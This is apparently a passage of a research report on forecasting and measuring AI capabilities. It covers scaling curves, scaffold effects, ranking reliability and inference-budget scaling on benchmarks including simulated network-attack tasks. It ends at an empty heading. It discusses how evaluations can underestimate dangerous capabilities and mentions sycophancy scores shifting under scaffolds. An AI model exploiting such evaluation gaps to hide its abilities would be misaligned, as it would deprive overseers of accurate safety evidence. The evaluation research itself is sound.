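Forecasters often have no access to a base model, but they can look at what other people have achieved with similar amounts of pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks they asked what score developers could attain, after ordinary post-training, from a given amount of pre-training compute C. They described the answer with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

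attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, y₀ sets the floor of the curve, and L sets how far it can climb.

An ordinary curve fit would run through the middle of the data and describe a typical model. To describe what is attainable, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted the 98th percentile, the level below which 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall. They used a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which charges different prices for errors in the two directions:

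loss = 0.98 × (score − curve) for a model above the curve
loss = 0.02 × (curve − score) for a model below it

The loss for a model above the curve is 49 times the loss for a model the same distance below it. If the curve moves up slightly, the loss falls for every model above it and rises for every model below it. These effects balance when 49 models lie below the curve for each one above, which puts the curve at the 98th percentile.

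The analysis did not use the highest score at each level of compute because a maximum tends to rise as people train more models, even if the methods have not improved. A single outlier can also determine it. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

To test whether the curve was stable, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, then fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. Their main measure was coverage error, the share of later models at or below the curve minus the intended 98%. For example, if 40 of 1,000 later models are above the curve instead of the expected 20, coverage is 96% and the error is −2 percentage points. A new kind of training recipe that got more out of the same compute would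 show up as a negative error, because more than 2% of later models would be above the old curve.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Gain from post-training | Coverage error in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% | Small | Within 2 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Small | Within 2 points |
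| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Small | Within 2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Small | Within 2 points |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Large | Somewhat outside at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Large | Outside, as the boundary kept rising |

The curve moved on the two benchmarks where post-training adds most. Base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, so a better post-training recipe can add little there, but they score well below it on mathematics. Stability across recipes therefore seems to depend largely on how much of a skill comes from pre-training, though six benchmarks are limited evidence for a general rule.

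An error within 2 points is also a weaker result than it sounds. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error can never be larger than +2, and an error of −2 means that twice as many models as intended beat the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks and three pairs of periods, the sigmoid missed its intended coverage by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. Including compute clearly helps, but much of the apparent accuracy comes from setting the line near the top of the data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also checked each curve only within the range of compute that both periods shared. Their test shows that the relation held for a few months at familiar sizes, but not whether it would hold for larger models.

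### Models released after March 2025

The leaderboard closed in March 2025, when developers were only beginning to release open models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore tested about 2,400 more open models that had never been on it. These models were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and included newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The researchers used the leaderboard's own procedure so that differences in testing would not change the scores.

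On five of the six benchmarks, the curves fitted to leaderboard models lay above the best new results. On the sixth, MATH Level 5, several new models scored well above the old curve. The improvement came mainly from models with a lot of pre-training compute, and those with little showed hardly any. The paper gives plotted curves for these later models but not the coverage figures it gives for earlier periods, so the finding of stability is less exact. Many of the added models are also fine-tuned versions of older bases such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, whose pre-training had not changed.

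A second analysis, by number of parameters and date, shows that some skills improved much more than others. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. This is consistent with the finding that models trained with little compute barely improved, because a developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on far more text.

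Zhang, Jin and colleagues expect to handle a new kind of recipe by refitting the curve once too many models exceed it. This is a sensible way to maintain the curve, but it works only after developers have released models that use the recipe. A forecaster in 2024 could not have predicted from the old data that the mathematics curve was about to rise.

### Reasoning training as a change of recipe

The clearest recent change of this kind began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older recipe would have needed to match the new models. Epoch AI based the estimate on a sigmoid fitted to the scores of OpenAI's earlier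 models against their pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the older recipe would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's compute to match o1. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

These estimates are uncertain, as Epoch AI stresses, because developers seldom disclose which base model a reasoning model was built on, and each curve had few data points. The gain also combines the effects of the new training and the longer thinking it makes possible. Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude and found that the two contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split equally, each contributes a little over threefold.

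The gain differed between skills here too. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The gain was large in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and very small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

The results on science questions are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI found a large gain on GPQA Diamond, whereas the GPQA curve in *Prescriptive Scaling* hardly moved. Most of the leaderboard's models were probably not reasoning models in Epoch AI's sense, which may explain the difference. The testing procedure may also matter, since a test that lets a model reason only briefly before answering would miss much of this gain. So the four steadier benchmarks may be stable only for the training recipes used by that leaderboard's models and under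 its testing procedure.

Since reasoning training became common, pre-training compute has also become a poorer measure of what a developer has put into a model. A September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a similar effect when they plotted leading closed models' scores against pre-training compute. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks showed no relation to compute, though scores on GPQA Diamond still rose with it.

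METR's tentative 2024 conclusion also now looks narrower. Its modest improvements to a finished GPT-4 added little, and nobody has shown otherwise for the methods it tried. But a model's developer has access to the weights and can use training methods that an outside evaluator cannot. Within six months, such methods produced the gain seen in o1.

### What the boundary implies for one model

A curve that holds for a population of models can predict individual models poorly. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 30% on MATH Level 5, where the attainable score is 54%. Other developers got much higher scores from similar compute, so there is good reason to expect that this model could improve. But the gap doesn't indicate whether the next version will score 35% or 54%, or whether its developer has found a recipe that will take it past the curve. About one model in fifty should be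 above the curve even if nothing has changed.

A single model can also improve greatly without affecting the curve. GPT-4 went from completing 5% of METR's tasks to completing 30%, with no change in its base model. If a 98th-percentile curve for those tasks had been at 40%, both versions would have been below it, and the coverage error would have been zero before and after. A developer who has to argue that a particular model lacks a dangerous ability would have had no warning from the coverage error.

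## Changes in the scaffold

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the same weights and games, Astra's best score was 62.7% under one scaffold and 99.9% under another.

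The first scaffold, the Standard harness, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The lowest adapter score came from the run with reasoning switched off. That run presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of the rest of the conversation probably matters too.

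OpenAI had investigated the same problem two months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra is consistent with this result.

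ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is probably the better guide to how Astra performs in ChatGPT, where OpenAI uses those features. It is also the relevant score for a safety argument.

Comparing scores from different harnesses distorts the trend across models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the launch coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points come from the change of scaffold.

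### What a scaffold does at each step

A scaffold first assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier steps. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied this text in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores in which a model acts through tools such as "Go" and "Take". Their plainest scaffold gave each tool a one-line description. The richest explained when each tool works and, at every step, listed the usable tools and the object the model was carrying. On chores with two objects to put away, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini succeeded 17% of the time with the plain version and 61% with the rich one, without any further training. Some of that gain is help with the task itself, because the simulator supplied the list of usable tools.

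The model then writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format, and the scaffold's parser turns it into an action. If the parser can't read the request, nothing happens. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a coding model that had resolved 52.6% of a benchmark's software issues under the scaffold used in its training. Under another scaffold, OpenCode, it resolved 8.4%, because in most attempts OpenCode could not parse any of its actions. The 8.4% score is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model can fix software.

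Next, the scaffold runs the tool and controls how much of the result the model sees. In the GAIA experiment described earlier, Starace's ReAct scaffold provided a web browser and the other two provided a search tool, so the same question could return different text. The scaffold also controls what stays in memory for later steps, and the ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds differed in this.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle errors. Some return the error message and let the model continue, while others use a second prompt to review the work and send it back. Among runs that hit a tool error on GAIA's harder questions, Starace's agents reached the right answer in 38% with the ReAct scaffold, 57% with the scaffold that had a planner and a rater, and 51% with the one that had a written plan. Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors, or that a plan may remain useful after a failed step, but did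 not test either explanation.

Finally, a stopping rule ends the attempt when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Thangarajah and colleagues allowed 100 turns, so a model that needed 110 turns to fix a bug would have failed. Token limits can have the same effect.

Small differences in how often each step fails add up over a long task. Suppose a task needs 30 tool calls, each call fails 2% of the time, and one failed call makes the whole task fail. The agent finishes 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the time. If the scaffold retries each failed call once, and the retry has an independent 2% chance of failing, the failure rate per call drops to 0.04% and an agent using the same model finishes about 99% of the time.

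### Which models are most sensitive

Before running the GAIA experiment, Starace registered the prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. If that were true, the problem would fade with time. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. The first two columns of figures leave out the runs that a software defect spoiled, and the last counts them as failures.

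| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, spoiled runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Within Anthropic's family of models, the prediction holds on the easier questions, where the gap shrinks from Haiku, the smallest, to Opus, the most capable. It fails on the harder questions, where the gap does not shrink steadily whether the spoiled runs are left out or counted as failures. Opus has the largest gap in the experiment if they are left out, and Haiku has the largest if they count as failures. Leaving them out could bias the comparison, because the defect occurred when a web-fetching tool returned a particular error, and the affected questions may not be typical. These results show that sensitivity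 does not always fall as models improve, but they do not show that it rises.

A likely reason is that a scaffold can only help where a model is neither failing at everything nor already succeeding. Opus answered 83% of the easier questions correctly under ReAct, which left little room for improvement. In ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini gained more from a richer scaffold than two much smaller models did, apparently because it could make better use of the extra information. If this is right, scaffold changes will affect a model's results most on tasks near the edge of its ability, which are the tasks that matter most when testing for a new dangerous capability.

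The best scaffold can also change with the difficulty of the task. When spoiled runs were counted as failures, ReAct was Opus's best scaffold on the easier questions and its worst on the harder ones. Starace had expected a written plan to help with questions that included documents, but only one in ten comparisons supported this, and that support disappeared when the spoiled runs were excluded. There were only 16 such questions, so this is weak evidence against planning. An evaluator who chooses a single scaffold by intuition could still easily choose the wrong one.

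### When the ranking reverses

If scaffolds helped every model equally, they would change the scores but not the order of the models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far the order depends on the scaffold. Their main data set has 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They define inter-scaffold reliability as a number from 0 to 1 that is high when two scaffolds rank the same models similarly on the same tasks:

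reliability = shared / (shared + unshared)

shared = σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/n

unshared = σ²(model × scaffold) + σ²(rest)/n

Here σ²(model) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, and n is the number of tasks. σ²(model × task) is the variance from some models being better suited to particular tasks, and it counts as shared because both scaffolds use the same tasks. σ²(model × scaffold) is the variance from some models being better suited to particular scaffolds, and σ²(rest) is all remaining variance, including chance. There is no term for the average effect of a scaffold because raising every model's score equally doesn't change their order.

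Suppose two models obtain these scores on a very large number of tasks:

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 56% | 53% |
| Model B | 46% | 68% | 57% |
| Average | 48% | 62% | 55% |

Model A wins with the plain scaffold and model B with the elaborate one. Each model's average is 2 points from the overall average of 55%, so σ²(model) is 2² = 4. The plain scaffold's average is 7 points below the overall average, so if A and B had responded to it equally, A would have scored 53 − 7 = 46%. It scored 50%, which is 4 points more. The other three scores are also 4 points away from what equal responses would give, so σ²(model × scaffold) is 4² = 16. With so many tasks, the terms divided by n vanish, and

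reliability = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2

In a two-by-two case like this one, the ranking reverses exactly when the result is below 0.5. Squaring the differences in a single table is a simplification. Hardy and colleagues instead estimate the variances from all the models, on a log-odds scale that works better near 0% and 100%.

The estimates of inter-scaffold reliability range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are rough. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. They do not overlap, so the difference between these two benchmarks is probably real.

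More tasks would not solve the problem, for the same reason that extra runs do not shrink Messing's design term. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of ranking the underlying models by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The same leaderboards rank complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Someone choosing between two finished products can therefore rely on the ranking much more than someone who plans to put the higher-ranked model into a different scaffold.

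Other evidence on rankings is more reassuring. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the rank order remained stable. Hardy and colleagues likewise find absolute scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Safety decisions, however, usually depend on comparing an absolute score with a threshold, so reliable rankings are of little use for them.

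A model can also get the same average score under two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A model that solves 50% of tasks under each of two scaffolds might solve 70% in total, because it solves some tasks under only one of them. An attacker who can try both scaffolds on each task would reach the higher figure.

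### Training in one scaffold, use in another

Developers increasingly train models to act inside a scaffold, and what a model learns in one scaffold may not carry over to others. Open-source training data for coding agents come largely from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models and their base models under four scaffolds, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Two of the fine-tuned models had been trained under OpenHands and two under other setups. The table shows the percentage of issues that each model resolved, with the gain over its base model in brackets.

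| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to the conventions of its training scaffold, because the fine-tuned models' scores spread over a wider range than the base models' scores. The range is wider in percentage points, but it is less clear that it is wider in proportion to the scores. The base model behind the first three rows drops from 29.0% under OpenHands to 8.0% under mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, keeping 28% of its score. Its fine-tuned versions keep between 31% and 71%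 of theirs. Eleven of the fine-tuned models' twelve scores outside OpenHands are also above the base model's. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are previously published results, while the other scores in the table come from new runs, which may exaggerate the gap between OpenHands and the other scaffolds.

Fine-tuning usually helped under the other scaffolds too, but by an unpredictable amount, which makes it hard to predict how a later version of a model will perform. SWE-Lego gained about 24 points under OpenHands. An evaluator who expected the same gain elsewhere would have overestimated it by 34 points for OpenCode and underestimated it by 6 points for mini-swe-agent.

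Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that the models had learned their scaffold's way of planning. They fine-tuned another coding model on 576 successful runs under Claude Code, each with a written plan followed by its execution. Without a separate planning step at test time, the model gained 10.0 points under Claude Code, 1.6 under OpenCode and 3.8 under mini-swe-agent. Most of the gain did not carry over to the other scaffolds, although they describe it as a transferable skill. The model also scored slightly higher on a newer release of Claude Code than on the release used in training (54.6% against 52.8%), so an ordinary software update does not necessarily undo the effect of training.

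Kim and colleagues used ALFWorld to test whether it matters when a richer scaffold is added. They trained small open models by reinforcement learning with either the plain scaffold or a richer one, then tested both groups with the richer one. Adding it only after training recovered little of the benefit. In the most striking case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the plain scaffold scored 20.7 points lower than its counterpart trained with a moderately rich scaffold, and 22.5 points lower than the one trained with the richest. Extra training in the new scaffold, at a fifth of the original budget, helped but still left gaps of 11.7 and 6.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

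An outside evaluator can build a better scaffold around a finished model but normally cannot retrain the model to use it. Their result may therefore underestimate what the developer could achieve by training the next version to use the same scaffold.

Even a cosmetic change to the scaffold can lower a model's score. Kim and colleagues renamed the 13 tools in ALFWorld and merged them into five, without changing what the tools could do. One model trained under the plain scaffold then succeeded only 2.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the same model before this training. Another, trained with the richest scaffold and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. The models were small, and most of the experiments used one simulated environment. A frontier model would probably handle renamed tools much better.

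### Do strong agents need less scaffolding?

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They tested agents on machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, which takes its tasks from the site Kaggle. In the simplest set-up, the model wrote a complete program in a chat reply and saw the error message if the program crashed. In another, the model had a shell and could read files, run code and correct its own mistakes. Giving the model shell access produced the largest improvement they measured.

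Beyond that, additional scaffolding added very little. Different strategies for searching candidate solutions gave similar results, and neither subagents nor parallel agents produced a significant gain. On a set of 14 competitions, a single agent earned medals in 55.7%, compared with 33.3% for three parallel agents that could message each other. Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their single agent, working in one long session with a few simple tools, with four published scaffolds over 24 hours on the same hardware. With the GLM 5.2 model, the single agent earned medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best published scaffold in 47.1%. With the weaker Gemma 4, one elaborate scaffold did better on average than the single agent, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

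The two findings are mostly compatible. Brilliantov and colleagues show that strong models gain little from extra layers on top of a shell, but the shell is part of the scaffold, and models did much worse without it. They say post-training for coding agents has made the extra layers unnecessary. That training probably used something close to a simple loop with a shell, so their result is roughly what one would expect from the ALFWorld results. Similarly, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, and Astra scored far lower under a scaffold that removed it. Strong models seem to need little from a scaffold beyond what they trained with, but can do much worse when a scaffold removes part of that.

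This explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested directly by moving a model such as GLM 5.2 to a scaffold with unfamiliar tools and measuring how much its performance drops. Opus 4.7's gains from structured scaffolds on GAIA are also harder to explain this way. They may partly reflect the different tools in the ReAct scaffold, or that Starace had switched reasoning off, which could make a written plan more useful.

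If the explanation is right, a developer who tests a strong model in a familiar scaffold with full access to tools needs less safety margin for the possibility that someone later adds another planner or a team of subagents. But the evidence for this comes mostly from one kind of work, and Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the agents they compared it with. The smaller margin also would not cover a scaffold that gives the model a new kind of access, as the shell did.

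### Safety scores

Scaffolds also affect scores on tests of what models tend to do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by only 0.8 points each. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce often dropped the answer options from a multiple-choice question before passing it on, so the workers were answering a different kind of question. The effect also varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

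Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions without the map-reduce scaffold. Changing the format moved the sycophancy score by 19.6 points but a control test of factual recall by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. However, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 9.2 points lower in the open-ended format. Part of each gap may come from the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

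## Changes in the inference budget

An evaluator has to choose an inference budget even when the weights and scaffold are fixed. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure, although the model might have succeeded with a larger budget.

### What a longer attempt adds

With more tokens, a model can reason for longer before it chooses an approach. It can take more steps, which matters in a task such as breaking into a network, where each step depends on the one before. It can also detect that a command failed, check its work by running it, and start again when an approach fails.

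An evaluator can spend the extra tokens on one long attempt or on several separate ones. Separate attempts raise the chance of at least one success, which pass@k measures, but this is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic checker, the results from the usual ways of picking the right answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

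Letting a model work longer on a single attempt used to do little to improve its results. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), many earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. That began to change with models released in November 2025, which made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on hacking tasks.

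### How much typical budgets miss

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in several fields. They ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, all in the same ReAct scaffold. The scaffold summarised earlier work whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, so that the attempt could continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half they received only an acknowledgement.

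The table compares the largest budget commonly used in published evaluations with the budget in this study. Gains are averages across the six models and are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in points on its own scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Typical budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
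| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so each task changes the score by 8.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. The gain with feedback is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, while the gain without feedback is more relevant to someone who asks a hard chemistry question and cannot check the answer.

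Even the second figure reflects lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

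One result seems to contradict the plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one answer above a pass mark of 0.38 rose from 50% to 78%. Some of this rise may be grading noise. Another model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24. Such errors do not cancel out when only the best of ten scores counts, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because they go in both directions. An answer that deserves 0.28 would pass about 34% of the time by luck, and if the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 98% of the time. The errors were partly clustered by question, so the true inflation is probably smaller.

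### The 25% and 22% figures

In its summary of this research, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that raising it to 5 million instead gave an improvement of about 22% on "maths and academic tasks", for which it names Humanity's Last Exam. Other outlets have repeated both figures, but AISI doesn't state whether they are relative gains or percentage points.

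The 22% gain is almost certainly relative. The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was only 11.9 points over a much wider range, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The average score at 5 million tokens was about 42%, so a relative gain of 22% would mean a rise of about 8 points, from about 34%.

It is less clear whether the software figure is also relative. If AISI used the same measure for both figures, it is, and with final scores of about 66% the gain would be roughly 13 points. This is compatible with the tiny software gains in the table because those start from larger token budgets. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses a good deal of improvement, nearly all of which comes before 7 or 16 million.

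### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag exercises. The minimum token count rose with human time along a power law. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that a week-long task takes billions.

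AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but does not say which quantity it applies to. If tokens grew no faster than human time, a task 60 times longer would need at most 60 times as many tokens, too few to raise the count from thousands to millions. The exponent therefore probably describes human time as a function of tokens. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, reports a similar relation, in which a tenfold increase in human time corresponds to about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

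A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, and evaluators could not have told from the result which ones could complete it with a larger budget.

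Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating higher scores at larger token budgets as evidence that extra tokens make a model better at a given task. People also need more hours for longer jobs, but that doesn't mean they become more skilled with each hour. A model that uses 30 million tokens on a 20-hour job may just need that many to do the work. A model that needs ten times as many tokens to raise its success rate on the same job by a few points is getting much less improvement per token. A benchmark with tasks of many lengths mixes the two effects.

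### The log-linear relation

On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula:

success = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 50% with 10 million. The base-10 logarithms of the budgets are 6 and 7, so b is 10 points per tenfold increase and a is 40 − 10 × 6 = −20. With 100 million tokens, the formula gives −20 + 10 × 8 = 60%. Each doubling of the token budget adds 10 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 3 points. Going from 40% to 50% takes 9 million more tokens per task, and going from 50% to 60% takes another 90 million.

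This shape probably arises because the many tasks in a benchmark require different minimum budgets. If those minimums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in budget makes the same additional share of tasks solvable. In the example, about 10% of tasks would need between 1 and 10 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

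### When the extrapolation fails

The straight line can't hold at every budget, since it would eventually pass 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026) instead fits agents' improvement over time with an S-shaped curve that levels off. The line may stop fitting well below 100% if the benchmark has no tasks that need between 10 and 100 million tokens, because raising the budget across that range would not let the model solve any more tasks.

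A model can also stop improving as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models budgets of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and three were still improving at that limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but near the top of the range. In an earlier round, AISI found that the best model it tested completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

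In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied how returns diminish within a long session. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. They rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

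Their baseline was an agent that starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best result. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, all from the same distribution, the first side has the best attempt with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, or a lead of 400 Elo points. Several agents improved faster than this at first, but when the researchers pooled the problems, all four had fallen below the baseline by the largest budgets. Past that point, continuing a session improved results less than starting afresh.

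A flat curve from one long session may underestimate what a model could achieve with the same number of tokens. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session with the same total of 100 million tokens, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. Ten short sessions did worse than three. McFadyen and colleagues also found no general rule for whether splitting the budget helps. Ten shorter attempts beat one long attempt by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse with the budget split.

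Sampling error also grows with extrapolation. If an evaluator ran 100 tasks once at each of the two budgets in the example, each measured score would have a standard error of about 5 points. The prediction for 100 million tokens is twice the second score minus the first, so its standard error would be about 11 points. Reading a whole curve from one set of long runs can also mislead because, as METR notes, an agent's strategy may depend on the budget it expects. Its progress after 1 million tokens of a 10-million-token run may therefore differ from what it would achieve with a limit of 1 million.

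### Token limits and the trend across models

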